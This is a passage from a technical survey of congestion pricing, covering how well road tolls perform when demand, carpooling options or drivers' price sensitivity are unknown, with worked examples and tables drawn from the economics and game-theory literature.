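Babaioff and colleagues do not study such restrictions, but other researchers have limited the toll-setter's ignorance in different ways, mostly by letting the toll-setter learn. In *Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences* (2022), drivers' destinations and values of time are private, but each driver's pair is drawn independently from the same distribution. The toll-setter adjusts road tolls using only the observed traffic flows. *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* keeps the game fixed while the toll-setter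 tries tolls and observes the resulting equilibria. The number of trials needed grows with the square of the number of roads. But the method assumes that the marginal-cost toll never falls as traffic grows, which excludes the kind of harm used in the lower-bound proof.

In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) adjust the toll slowly towards the harm that one more user currently does to others, while people adapt more quickly. They prove that the toll can come to rest only at a social optimum, assuming that each toll leads to a unique equilibrium and that the social cost is strictly convex. The lower-bound example violates the convexity assumption. Suppose everyone would lose 0.1 by giving up the resource. If the toll starts at 0.2, nobody uses the resource. The next user would add harm at a rate of 1, so the toll rises towards 1, use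 stays at zero, and the social cost is nearly ten times the optimum. If the toll starts at 0.05, everyone uses the resource, and the toll falls to 0.01.

A deliberate experiment would work better here than gradual adjustment. With a constant toll of 0.09, everyone joins under the broad demand and almost nobody does under the narrow one. The toll-setter could therefore tell which demand it faces and choose the right toll, provided demand did not change afterward.

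The toll-setter could also ask people about their preferences before setting the toll, as Bandhu and Lahkar propose. Kaplow and Shavell describe a scheme in which each polluting firm reports how much it would pollute at each tax rate, and the state adds up the reports and then sets the rate. They note that this works almost perfectly with many firms, since no single firm can influence the rate much. Sandholm likewise finds that a mechanism based on people's reports does not need the concavity condition, but the planner would have to punish those who disobey.

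Knowing demand is enough only because the toll-setter also knows the harm. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, studies a regulator who knows how strongly people want a good and the average external effect of consuming it, but not whose consumption has the largest effect. The regulator can set any price schedule based on a person's own consumption and wants the highest welfare in the worst case. The best policy is a maximum on consumption for harmful goods and a minimum for beneficial ones. A vaccination subsidy, for instance, may leave out the people whose vaccination would protect others most, so the best policy is either a mandate or no intervention. If the regulator knows that the people who most want the good also help others most by consuming it, a uniform subsidy equal to the average benefit is optimal. Each person's external effect in this model is proportional to their own consumption,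 so marginal harm does not fall and cannot trap people in a bad equilibrium, and the loss comes entirely from not knowing whose consumption has the largest effect.

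## What changes when people can share cars or avoid the congestion altogether?

In the game analysed so far, people who do not use the resource add nothing to the harm but suffer all of it. Many alternatives to driving do not fit both assumptions. A passenger in a shared car still takes up some road space, and a train passenger is not delayed by traffic. Babaioff and colleagues analyse both cases.

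### Sharing a car

Suppose everyone travels by road, either alone in a private car or in a shared vehicle. Two numbers, both below 1, describe the shared ride. The relative load κ is the road load that one shared-ride passenger adds, as a fraction of the load from a private car. In a full four-person car, κ is 1/4. The toll share τ is the fraction of a private car's toll that one shared-ride passenger pays. It is 0 if shared cars are exempt, and 1/4 if four passengers split the full toll equally.

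When a fraction x of people drive alone, the total load on the road is

y = x + κ·(1 − x).

Delay and toll now depend on y, and α is the inconvenience of sharing. Everyone suffers the same delay, so it again cancels when people compare their options. Sharing saves a person the fraction 1 − τ of the toll, so x is an equilibrium exactly when

α(x⁻) ≥ (1 − τ)·t(y) ≥ α(x⁺).

The social cost is

SC(x) = l(y) + ∫ α(z) dz, with the integral running from x to 1.

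A person who switches from sharing to driving alone adds 1 − κ to the load and pays an extra (1 − τ)·t(y). The extra payment equals the extra harm if the toll is

t(y) = l′(y)·(1 − κ)/(1 − τ).

If l is convex, every equilibrium under this toll is optimal.

| Alternative to driving alone | Relative load κ | Toll share τ | Toll on a private car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus that adds no load, exempt | 0 | 0 | l′ |
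| Four-person carpool, exempt | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 of l′ |
| Four-person carpool, full toll | 1/4 | 1/4 | l′ |
| Three-person carpool, exempt | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 of l′ |
| Two-person carpool, half toll | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 of l′ |
| Two-person carpool, exempt | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 of l′ |

If four-person carpools are exempt from the toll, a solo driver who joins one saves the whole toll but removes only three quarters of a car from the road, so the toll should be three quarters of l′. If carpools pay the full toll and their members split it equally, the driver saves only three quarters of it, so the toll should be l′. Yang and Huang (1999), in *Carpooling and congestion pricing in a multilane highway with high-occupancy-vehicle lanes*, likewise found that the best toll on a highway without carpool lanes is the same for every vehicle, however many people it carries.

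The two carpool tolls lead to the same split between sharing and driving alone, but they are not equivalent if people have other options. Under the full toll, a solo driver pays l′ and a carpooler pays a quarter of l′, which equals the harm each adds. Under the exemption, each pays a quarter of l′ less. People still choose correctly between sharing and driving alone, but those who could stay at home have too little reason to do so.

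*Express Lane Discounts*, a guide to tolled lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, describes lanes that combine several of these rules. Cars with three or more people travel free, and two-person cars pay half the toll on some highways and nothing on others. Where pairs pay half, a solo toll of 2/3 of l′ gives people the right incentive to travel alone, in pairs or in threes. Where pairs travel free, no single solo toll gives the right incentive for both pairs and threes, and a pair saves nothing in tolls by picking up a third person. This comparison leaves out the highway's other lanes. Yang and Huang found that when carpools have their own lanes, the best tolls differ between lanes.

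### What a toll adds to the incentive to share

Without a toll, nobody who dislikes sharing a car has a reason to do it, because a carpooler spends as long in traffic as a solo driver. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2025), in *Congestion Pricing, Carpooling, and Commuter Welfare*, stress that passengers can split a toll, but each of them suffers the whole delay. In their model of a morning bottleneck, two people can share a car at an inconvenience of Δ each. Nobody shares without a toll, and a constant toll of 2Δ is enough to make everyone share. The equilibrium condition above gives the same figure, since each partner saves half the toll when τ = 1/2.

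Singapore exempted four-person carpools when it began charging cars to enter the city centre in the morning in 1975. Holland and Watson report in *Measuring the impacts of Singapore's area license scheme* that 73 percent fewer cars entered during the charged hours, while the number of carpools rose by about 60 percent. Carpools went from less than 7 percent of these cars to 37 percent. Drivers also had options that the model leaves out, such as entering earlier. In the half hour before charging began each morning, 23 percent more cars entered than before the scheme.

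Singapore ended the carpool exemption in 1989, according to the National Library Board's *Area Licensing Scheme*. In the model, ending the exemption leaves the incentive to share unchanged only if the toll rises by a third. Singapore instead cut the daily charge for a private car from S$5 to S$3 as it extended charging to the evening. Each person's daily saving from joining a four-person carpool fell from S$5 to S$2.25.

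### Why the earlier bounds carry over

The ride-sharing game is equivalent to the original game. If we treat l(y) as the externality function and (1 − τ)·t(y) as the toll, both as functions of x, the equilibrium condition and the social cost have exactly the same form as before. The toll-setter loses no freedom, because any toll in the original game corresponds to a toll in the new one.

The rewritten externality function has slope (1 − κ)·l′(y). The factor 1 − κ is the same at every level of use, so it cancels from any ratio of slopes. The guarantees of 1 for convex harm, γ for nearly convex harm, √H for a constant toll, and √D therefore still hold if the toll-setter multiplies each toll by (1 − κ)/(1 − τ).

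Only loads between κ and 1 can occur, so only slopes in that range count towards H and D. This can make a problem easier by excluding the steep slopes. At the lake, the steep part of the harm ends at a load of 0.12. If the alternative to a private motorboat is a motorboat shared by four people instead of a rowing boat, the load is always at least 0.25. The marginal externality is then always 0.1, so a constant toll is optimal for every demand.

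The change is larger for l(x) = √x, for which every toll fails in the original game. With four-person carpools, the load stays between 1/4 and 1, and the slope of l only halves over that range. A toll can then guarantee a ratio of √2, and even without a toll the ratio is at most l(1)/l(1/4) = 2. Babaioff and colleagues mention a minibus that carries 20 passengers and adds as much load as two cars, so κ is 1/10. The guarantee for √x is then about 1.8 with a toll and 3.2 without one. The ratio for this function can be infinite only if the alternative adds no load at all.

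Even with sharing, the taxed price of anarchy is still infinite for the family of all non-decreasing functions. Babaioff and colleagues prove that √H is still the best possible guarantee for any fixed κ and τ. In their example, there is no harm up to the load κ, then harm rises steeply over a short range and gently after that. The two demands from the original proof work here too.

### An alternative that avoids the congestion

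In the second variant, people choose between driving and a train. Train passengers cause no delay on the road, suffer none and pay no toll. The person at position i has a cost of l(x) + t(x) by car and α(i) by train. The delay no longer cancels, and the equilibrium condition becomes

α(x⁻) ≥ l(x) + t(x) ≥ α(x⁺).

Only the drivers bear the delay, so the social cost is

SC(x) = x·l(x) + ∫ α(z) dz, with the integral running from x to 1.

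If everyone's alternative cost is 1 and l(x) = x, the train model is the same as Pigou's two roads, with the train as the long road. In the general model, the cost of taking the train can differ from person to person.

Delay now discourages driving even without a toll, so the 4/3 bound for road networks applies again. For l(x) = x, the untolled price of anarchy over all demands is 4/3 instead of infinite.

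Unknown demand matters more here than in the version of Pigou's roads that Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues use. They vary the amount of traffic but keep the cost of the long road at 1, so a constant toll of 1/2 is optimal for any amount. If the train instead costs everyone only 0.5, that toll keeps everybody off the road, and the social cost is 0.5 rather than the roughly 0.44 it would be if a quarter of the people drove. The marginal-cost toll x·l′(x), which equals x on this road, produces the optimum in both cases.

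### Why every toll can still fail

Babaioff and colleagues prove that the taxed price of anarchy is unbounded in the train model as well. For any number Z above 1 and a tiny ε, they construct a road on which

- delay is zero until the share of drivers reaches ε − ε/Z²,
- delay then rises in a straight line to 1/Z at a share of ε,
- delay stays at 1/Z for all higher shares.

Let p = l(ε) + t(ε) be the travel time plus the toll when a share ε drives. The opponent considers only p.

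If p is at least 1, the opponent picks a demand in which the train would cost everyone p. Everyone is then indifferent, so a share of ε is an equilibrium. Almost everybody takes the train, so the social cost is at least 1 − ε. If they all drove, each person's delay, and therefore the social cost, would be 1/Z. The ratio is therefore at least (1 − ε)·Z.

If p is below 1, the train would cost p for people up to position ε and nothing for the rest. It is again an equilibrium for a share ε of people to drive, with a social cost of ε/Z. Moving the last ε/Z² of the drivers to the train would remove all delay from the road and cost those drivers p each, for a total below ε/Z². The ratio of the equilibrium's social cost to the optimal social cost is therefore greater than Z.

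Whatever the toll, the ratio is at least (1 − ε)·Z, and Z can be as large as we like.

With Z = 10 and ε = 0.01, the delay starts when 0.99 percent of people drive and reaches its maximum of 0.1 at 1 percent. Under the first demand, people stay off a road that could carry all of them with a modest delay. Under the second, one driver in a hundred causes all the delay for the others.

| Full price of driving at a share of 1% | First demand: cost relative to everyone driving | Second demand: cost relative to a delay-free road |
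|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 20 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 2 | 19.8 | 5 |

### When a toll does work

Babaioff and colleagues give no positive result for the train model, but their earlier arguments yield one. The total delay x·l(x) changes with use at the rate

m(x) = l(x) + x·l′(x),

which is the marginal social cost of driving. (Here m and M are functions of x, not the smallest and largest slopes of earlier sections.) Since total delay is zero when nobody drives, the social cost is the area under m to the left of x plus the area under α to the right of x. This is the social cost of the original game with m in place of l′ and no harm at zero use. The full price l(x) + t(x) replaces the toll in the equilibrium condition.

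The toll-setter can therefore treat the full price as the toll of the original game, except that the full price cannot be lower than the delay l(x) unless the toll is negative.

If m never falls, the right full price is m(x), so the toll is the marginal-cost toll x·l′(x), which is never negative. As in road networks, every equilibrium is then optimal, and the taxed price of anarchy is 1. Even l(x) = √x meets this condition, because then m(x) = 1.5·√x.

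If m sometimes falls, let D be the largest fall of m instead of l′, and assume it is finite. Let M(x) be the lowest value of m at or beyond x. The earlier two-case proof shows that a full price of √D·M(x) guarantees a ratio of at most √D. The toll is

t(x) = √D·M(x) − l(x).

This toll is never negative. Since l never falls, m(z) = l(z) + z·l′(z) ≥ l(z) ≥ l(x) for every level z ≥ x. The lowest value of m(z) over these levels, M(x), is therefore at least l(x), and √D is at least 1.

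On the road from the lower-bound proof, m peaks at Z + 1/Z when a share ε drives and drops to 1/Z immediately afterwards, so D is Z² + 1. For Z = 10, the toll guarantees a ratio of √D, or about 10.05, which is almost the best possible for this road because no toll can guarantee less than 9.9. The toll is zero until delay begins, jumps to about 1.005, and falls to about 0.905 as the delay rises to 0.1. The marginal-cost toll reaches 10 during the rise and is zero beyond it, and it guarantees only a ratio of D, or 101.

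### How steep the delay must be

How far m can fall depends on the elasticity of delay, x·l′(x)/l(x), the percentage by which delay rises when use rises by 1 percent. If this elasticity never exceeds E, then m(x) is at most (1 + E)·l(x). At any higher level of use, m is at least l(x). So D is at most 1 + E, and the loss under the best toll can be large only if delay rises very steeply somewhere. In the lower-bound proof with Z = 10, the elasticity reaches 100.

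A limited elasticity also bounds the loss without a toll. By the same argument as for affine costs, the untolled ratio is at most the ratio for Pigou's two roads with a delay of x^E. The next table compares this bound with the guarantee √D. The S-shaped curves are the logistic curves from the earlier comparison of H and D.

| Externality function | Everyone bears the harm: guarantee under a toll | Only users bear it: no toll | Only users bear it: toll √D·M(x) − l(x) |
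|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, 1/2) | 1.62 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| The lake | 2.37 | 1.33 | 1.35 |
| S-shaped, steepest at 0.2 | 27.3 | 1.44 | 1.18 |
| S-shaped, steepest at 0.5 | 6.1 | 1.90 | 1.35 |
| √x | infinite | 1.17 | 1 |

The flat parts of these functions worsen the outcome far less when non-users escape the harm. In the original game, the marginal externality falls towards zero once harm levels off, but each new driver in the train model still suffers the full delay, so the marginal social cost of driving stays at or above l(x).

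In the first two rows, charging nothing has a slightly better guarantee than the toll, because √D allows for the worst errors in both directions, while an untolled road can only attract too many drivers. A toll-setter can choose whichever guarantee is better.

Measurements from Bogotá fall in this mild range. In *Measuring the Cost of Congestion in Highly Congested City*, Akbar and Duranton (2017) combined a survey of residents' trips with travel times from Google Maps. They estimated that the elasticity of travel time with respect to the number of travellers is close to zero in light traffic, peaks at about 0.20 as traffic builds up, and becomes small again in heavy traffic. Travel time in Bogotá thus flattens at high use, which can make a marginal-cost toll fail. But with E = 0.2, D is at most 1.2. The toll guarantees a ratio of about 1.10, and charging nothing guarantees 1.07.

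Akbar and Duranton attribute the low elasticity to local streets that stay relatively uncongested, and note that studies of single road segments find much stronger effects. The figures therefore apply to a charge for driving anywhere in the city, not to a toll on one bottleneck. Using another study's data, which they consider problematic, they calculate an elasticity of about 0.65 for central Yokohama. If the elasticity never exceeded 0.65, the untolled ratio would still be at most 1.22.

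These bounds cover only delay, but a train passenger who avoids the traffic jam may still breathe the exhaust. If driving also causes a harm e(x) that everyone bears, the marginal social cost of driving is m(x) + e′(x), and the marginal-cost toll is x·l′(x) + e′(x). The guarantee √D then depends on the largest fall in the marginal social cost. Pollution whose marginal harm drops sharply weakens the guarantee only slightly if delay makes up most of that cost, but on an empty road it can restore the large losses of the original game.

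## How well do tolls work in road networks when demand or drivers' sensitivity to prices is unknown?

If total delay x·l(x) is convex on every road, a marginal-cost toll that varies with traffic produces the optimum at every level of demand. A fixed toll is simpler to run and lets drivers know the price before they set out, but it may be wrong if the authority misjudges demand.

### A fixed toll based on a wrong forecast

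Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues use Pigou's two roads to show what happens when a toll is set for the wrong demand. Suppose the authority expects a demand of 1/4. At that demand everyone should take the narrow road, so the authority sets the marginal-cost toll of 1/4 there. If demand turns out to be 1, drivers fill the narrow road until its travel time plus the toll, x + 1/4, equals the wide road's travel time of 1, so three quarters of them take it. The total travel time is 9/16 + 1/4 = 13/16, compared with 3/4 at the optimum and 1 without a toll.

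A toll of 1/2 is optimal at every demand. If demand is at most 1/2, travel time plus toll on the narrow road never exceeds 1, so everyone takes it, as they should. If demand is higher, the toll keeps traffic on the narrow road at 1/2, which is also optimal.

The toll of 1/4 is half the correct one but achieves three quarters of the possible saving. At a demand of 1, a fixed toll τ between 0 and 1 gives a total cost of 3/4 + (τ − 1/2)², so halving the error in the toll cuts the extra cost above the optimum to a quarter of its size. Paul and colleagues prove similarly that, in larger networks with power-function delays, the extra cost grows at most with the square of the error in the tolls, provided that every road slows down with traffic and that no road empties or nearly empties because of the error.

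Wrong tolls can do more damage if they close off a useful route. The standard example is a network that Dietrich Braess devised in 1968. Two routes lead from the origin to the destination. One follows a narrow road and then a wide road, and the other follows a wide road and then a narrow one. Each narrow road takes time x, and each wide road takes time 1. A middle road that takes no time connects the two routes, so drivers can use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones.

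This shortcut is best in light traffic, but in heavy traffic it overloads the narrow roads. At a demand of 2, nobody should use it. Each narrow road then carries 1 unit of traffic, and the marginal-cost toll on each is 1. If the authority leaves these tolls in place when demand falls to 1/2, drivers still avoid the shortcut, because it means paying two tolls instead of one. Each driver's cost is then 1.25, whereas without tolls all drivers would take the shortcut at a cost of 1.

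| Demand | Optimal cost per driver | No toll | Toll of 1 on each narrow road | Toll of 1/2 on the middle road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.13 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 3/4 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.38 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

As demand shrinks towards zero, the optimal cost per driver does too, but under the tolls of 1 it stays above 1. The ratio therefore has no upper limit. A toll of 1/2 on the middle road, by contrast, is optimal at every demand. (Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues print a forecast of 1 and a middle toll of 1 for this example. With the costs given here, the forecast has to be 2, and their own theorem gives a middle toll of 1/2.)

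### Fixed tolls that are right at every demand

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that such tolls exist in every network where each road's cost has the form

l(x) = t + a·x^β,

with the same power β on all roads. Here t is the road's travel time when it is empty, and both t and a may differ between roads. The reason is that the marginal cost of traffic on such a road can be rewritten as

t + (β + 1)·a·x^β = (β + 1)·[l(x) − t·β/(β + 1)].

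If the authority pays each driver a subsidy of t·β/(β + 1), the driver's net cost on every road is the marginal cost divided by β + 1. Drivers then rank routes as a planner would, whatever the traffic. In Pigou's example β is 1, so the subsidy on the wide road is 1/2. Charging 1/2 on the narrow road has the same effect, because drivers' choices depend only on the difference in cost between the routes. For a narrow road with delay x^p, the corresponding toll is p/(p + 1), which is also optimal at every level of demand.

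This guarantee holds for no other kind of cost function. For any other smooth, increasing cost function c with strictly convex total cost, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues construct a network of two parallel roads, with costs c(x) and c(x) + t, where no fixed toll is optimal at every demand. Such tolls can also fail to exist when the costs of two roads depend on different powers of traffic. Suppose one road costs x and the other costs 1/2 + x², where x is the traffic on that road. Only a toll of 1/4 on the first road makes drivers start using the second at the same demand as in the optimum, but at higher demand this toll no longer splits traffic optimally. The loss can still be small. At a demand of 2, the total cost is 2.40 under this toll and 2.35 at the optimum.

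An authority that wants to avoid subsidies can always do so if the network has no loops, meaning that nobody can return to a junction after leaving it. The junctions can then be numbered so that every road leads from a lower number to a higher one. If the authority adds a charge to each road proportional to the difference between the numbers at its two ends, the total toll rises by the same amount on every route between the same two junctions, so nobody changes route. A large enough charge makes all the tolls non-negative.

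In networks with loops, subsidies may be unavoidable. In one example, the best traffic pattern uses a connecting road in one direction when traffic is light and in the other when it is heavy. The tolls for the two directions must add to −1.5, so at least one is a subsidy. Even then, if all drivers share the same origin and destination, the authority can raise the other tolls enough to avoid losing money overall.

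These results assume that everyone travels regardless of price. If people can stay at home, the level of the tolls matters as well as the differences in tolls between routes. At a demand of 1/4 on Pigou's roads, a driver on the narrow road delays others by only 1/4 but pays 1/2. This does no harm to route choice, but it would keep at home some people who should travel.

### Outdated tolls on real networks

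Paul and colleagues measure how well tolls perform when demand changes. They calculate tolls for a base demand, keep them fixed, and take the highest ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost over a set of shifted demands. As in the taxed price of anarchy, the tolls are set before the worst demand is chosen, but here that demand must come from a limited set.

Their eight networks range from Sioux Falls, with 76 road links, to a simplified Chicago, with 2,950. The others are Anaheim, Barcelona, Winnipeg, eastern Massachusetts and two districts of Berlin. They increased demand up to threefold, either everywhere or mainly on trips through bottlenecks. Without any toll, the ratio was at most 1.094 at the base demand and at most 1.20 after the increases, so even with no tolls the outcome in these cases would be at most 20% worse than the optimum.

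They also tried to make outdated tolls more robust by adding a charge on likely bottlenecks, which they identified from the map alone. The charge is highest on roads whose end junctions connect to many other roads but offer few short detours. On four of the networks, it brought bottleneck traffic 13 to 20 percent closer to the optimum when demand grew mainly at bottlenecks, and 22 to 29 percent closer when demand grew everywhere. On Sioux Falls and Chicago, their calibration set the charge to zero. Across all eight networks, the worst cost ratio rose or fell by at most about a quarter of a percent, so the charge did not noticeably reduce total delay.

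An authority often cannot observe the new demand or cannot change tolls frequently. This is a bigger obstacle than recalculating the tolls, since finding the optimum took half a second for Sioux Falls and about two minutes for Chicago. Where all roads have the same power in their delay formula, the tolls of Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues would avoid the problem, but Paul and colleagues do not test them. With fourth-power delays, drivers under the simplest version of these tolls would receive four fifths of the value of the time it takes to drive each road when it is empty. Because city streets contain loops, the authority might not be able to replace all these subsidies with charges.

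### When drivers weigh time and money differently

An authority that knows exactly how much delay a driver causes still has to convert that delay into money. The right conversion depends on drivers' price sensitivity, the delay they consider as bad as paying one unit of money. Someone who values an hour at €20 treats a toll of €5 like a delay of 15 minutes. The authority will set tolls too low to change many choices if it overestimates this sensitivity, and so high that too many drivers leave the tolled roads if it underestimates it.

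In *Social Coordination in Unknown Price-Sensitive Populations*, Brown and Marden study networks with affine costs where all drivers have the same sensitivity s. The authority knows only that s lies between S_L and S_U. It multiplies every marginal-cost toll by a common factor k, so a road with cost a·x + b has a toll of k·a·x. The tolls are exactly right if k·s = 1.

On Pigou's roads, a share 1/(1 + k·s) of drivers then takes the narrow road. The total cost is

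1 − k·s/(1 + k·s)².

This is lowest at k·s = 1, and it is the same for any value of k·s as for its reciprocal. Charging twice the correct toll is therefore exactly as bad as charging half of it. The best factor is

k = 1/√(S_L·S_U),

which makes the toll too low for the least sensitive drivers by the same proportion as it is too high for the most sensitive. Brown and Marden prove that this factor is best in every affine network where drivers use all routes when there is no toll. The guarantee depends only on the ratio of S_U to S_L, and Pigou's roads are a worst case.

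If the range is tenfold, between 24 and 76 percent of drivers take Pigou's narrow road, depending on their sensitivity. The total cost is about 0.82 at both extremes, which is 1.09 times the optimum. (The paper's text gives 1.083, but its formula gives 1.090.)

A fixed toll is much less reliable. Under a toll that varies with traffic, drivers who leave the road lower its price, which limits any overreaction. A fixed toll has no such effect. With a tenfold range, the best fixed toll on Pigou's narrow road leaves anywhere between 9 and 91 percent of drivers on it. Brown and Marden, in *Optimal Mechanisms for Robust Coordination in Congestion Games*, prove that fixed tolls cannot have a better guarantee than the last column of this table, even if the authority tailors them to the network:

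| Highest sensitivity relative to lowest | Guarantee with scaled marginal-cost tolls | Best possible guarantee with fixed tolls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 1.22 | 1.32 |

They also show that no rule for setting non-negative fixed tolls from each road's own cost function is optimal in every network, even if the authority knows drivers' sensitivity. But if costs are affine and the sensitivity is known, paying drivers half the value of each road's travel time when empty is optimal in every network.

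### What the toll-setter gains from more information

Without the assumption that drivers already use every route, a toll can increase average travel time. Suppose the travel time is x on one road, where x is the fraction of drivers using it, and always 2.74 on the other. Everyone should take the first road, and without a toll everyone does. If sensitivity can vary tenfold and all drivers are at the top of the range, the toll with k = 1/√(S_L·S_U) sends about a third of them to the slower road. Average travel time rises by 37 percent, a larger increase over the optimum than selfish driving can cause in any affine network without tolls.

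Ferguson, Brown and Marden, in *Value of Information in Incentive Design*, drop the assumption for networks of two parallel roads with affine costs, and also let sensitivity differ between drivers. If the authority must use the same factor k for every pair of roads, the best k for a tenfold range of sensitivities is about 0.23/S_L instead of 0.32/S_L, and the guarantee is 1.18. If it knows which pair it is tolling, it can restore the guarantee of 1.09 by using the higher factor on pairs where even the least sensitive drivers would then use both roads, and charging nothing on other pairs.

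| What the authority knows about sensitivities | Guarantee with one rule for all pairs of roads | Guarantee with a rule for the particular pair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, except that they are above zero | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| A tenfold range | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| The range and the average | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| The full distribution | 1.14 | 1 |

If the authority knows the range of sensitivities, learning about the roads improves the guarantee more than learning the average sensitivity. Knowing the full distribution is no better than knowing the average unless the authority also knows the roads. The table gives worst-case values, so knowing the average can help much more than those values indicate. For example, if the average is close to S_L, few drivers can be highly sensitive.

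The final entry of 1 reflects a more general result. Several earlier teams have worked out exactly which traffic patterns tolls can produce when drivers value time differently and traffic does not change over time, according to *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows* (Graf, Harks and Schwarz, 2026). That paper extends the analysis to traffic that changes over time. If all drivers share a destination and every road takes some time to travel even when empty, then, under a technical condition, suitable tolls can produce any pattern in which no driver continues past the destination. But these tolls vary over time, and the authority has to know the drivers' preferences to calculate them.

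### Very high tolls and capped tolls

An authority can also overcome its ignorance by charging a lot. Brown and Marden propose a toll of k·[l(x) + x·l′(x)], which is k times the road's full marginal cost, including the driver's own delay. A driver with sensitivity s then compares routes by

l(x) + s·k·[l(x) + x·l′(x)].

If k is very large, the first term hardly matters, so every driver chooses almost entirely by marginal cost. Brown and Marden prove that the ratio tends to 1 as k grows, in any network with convex costs and for any mixture of sensitivities above some positive minimum S_L. If all drivers have the same unknown sensitivity, the ratio is at most 1 + 1/(k·S_L). To guarantee a ratio of at most 1.05 from this bound, k·S_L must be at least 20, so even the least sensitive drivers would experience the toll as at least 20 times the marginal cost.

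Lower tolls are often enough. In a simulated network of 13 roads with fourth-power delays, one group of drivers was a thousand times as sensitive to tolls as the others. The ratio was 1.31 without tolls, 1.19 at k = 0.1, and below 1.05 for k of 5 or more. Brown and Marden then simulated 2,314 variations with random roads and different populations. At k = 0.5, three quarters had a ratio below 1.01.

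High tolls may be politically impossible, and they may stop people from travelling at all. Brown and Marden therefore calculate the best tolls below a cap, for parallel roads with affine costs that all carry traffic without tolls. The best toll on a road with cost a·x + b is k₁·a·x + k₂·b. Under a low cap, k₂ is zero and the toll is a scaled marginal-cost toll. Under a higher cap, the k₂·b term adds a charge for long roads, which discourages highly sensitive drivers from switching to them.

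The next table applies their formula to a tenfold range of sensitivities, assuming that no road takes longer than 1 when empty or slows by more than 1 when everyone uses it. The first column gives the cap as the delay that the least sensitive driver finds equally bad.

| Highest permitted toll | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 1.004 |

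Moderate tolls bring most of the improvement. Tolls capped at 1 remove almost nine tenths of the worst-case loss, although the most sensitive drivers would experience a toll of 1 as a delay of 10.

### Tolls that make some networks worse

A toll with a good worst-case ratio may not improve every network. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (Brown and Marden, 2019) compares tolled traffic with untolled traffic instead of with the optimum. Its main example adds a separate road with a constant cost of 3 to the Braess network. Demand is 2, half the drivers ignore tolls, and the other half have a sensitivity of 1.

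Without tolls, the drivers split evenly between the two ordinary routes and leave the shortcut empty. Each driver has a delay of 2, and the total delay of 4 is optimal. Under marginal-cost tolls, the drivers who ignore tolls can all end up on the shortcut. This fills both narrow roads and raises the toll on each to 1. The sensitive drivers avoid the tolls by taking the separate road, with a delay of 3. Total delay rises from 4 to 5.

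Other tolls share this problem with marginal-cost tolls. Suppose the authority calculates each road's toll only from that road's cost function and current traffic. Brown and Marden prove that if drivers' sensitivities can differ and come arbitrarily close to zero, any such rule that improves the worst-case ratio over all networks must increase delay in at least one network. This is consistent with the success of very high tolls, which requires a positive minimum sensitivity.

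On parallel roads, safe tolls do exist. They are exactly those of the form

k₁·l(x) + k₂·x·l′(x),

where k₂ is not negative, k₁ is above −1/S_U, and k₂ is at most k₁ + 1/S_U. For a plain marginal-cost toll, k₁ is zero, so k₂ can be at most 1/S_U. The authority must therefore set the toll as if everyone were as sensitive as the most sensitive driver.

This caution weakens the guarantee. For affine costs and a tenfold range of price sensitivities, the safe marginal-cost toll guarantees a ratio of 1.25, compared with 1.18 for the best scaling factor on two roads. Adding a charge for the driver's own delay allows higher tolls that are still safe. With k₂ = 1/S_L and k₁ = 1/S_L − 1/S_U, the guarantee improves to 1.06.

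For general networks, Brown and Marden show that the two aims conflict even if all drivers have the same unknown sensitivity. When the authority chooses k₁ and k₂ below some limit to get the best worst-case ratio, the worst cases include networks that needed no toll. The pair of roads costing x and 2.74 illustrates how this happens.

### Learning tolls from observed traffic

So far we have assumed that the authority knows how travel time on each road increases with traffic. If it does not, it can use the trial-and-error algorithm in *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games*. After each change in the tolls, the authority sees the traffic and travel time on every road, but only at the new equilibrium.

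The marginal-cost toll depends on the slope of a road's cost function. The authority cannot observe it directly, so it estimates the slope from two nearby equilibria, dividing the change in the road's travel time by the change in its traffic. It then multiplies the slope by the traffic to get the toll. The algorithm repeats this at many traffic levels and joins the estimates with straight lines.

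A small change in a toll may move so many drivers that the equilibria before and after it are too far apart to reveal the slope. The algorithm prevents this by adding to every road a small charge that rises with traffic, which makes the equilibrium unique and keeps it from jumping. A small change may also move nobody, because all drivers clearly prefer their current route. The algorithm then adjusts the tolls until some drivers are indifferent between two routes, so that the next small change makes them switch. It stops when no plausible toll at the unexplored traffic levels would change the equilibrium.

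The upper bound on the number of trials is finite but very large. Suppose no road's cost exceeds 1 and the slope of each cost function changes at a rate of at most 1. On a network with 76 roads, like Sioux Falls, the algorithm is then guaranteed to come within 0.05 of the optimal social cost only after almost 1.4 million rounds, each with up to two sets of tolls. It may need far fewer in practice, but the paper conjectures that no method can have a bound that grows more slowly with the number of roads.

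The authority also needs an upper limit on how quickly the slopes change, and the marginal-cost toll must never fall as traffic grows. Drivers have to reach equilibrium after every trial, or at least often enough for the observations to be informative. They must all weigh tolls against time in the same known way, so the algorithm does not solve the problem of unknown sensitivity. Demand has to stay constant during the trials. If it changes afterwards, traffic may reach levels the algorithm never explored, where the tolls are still guesses.

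## How close to the optimum can tolls bring a finite number of drivers?

When drivers form a continuum and total delay is convex on every road, the marginal-cost toll makes every equilibrium optimal. With finitely many drivers, the same toll can lead to an equilibrium with three times the optimal total delay, even if delay on each road rises linearly with traffic. Other tolls guarantee a smaller ratio of equilibrium delay to optimal delay, but it is still well above 1.

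### Atomic congestion games

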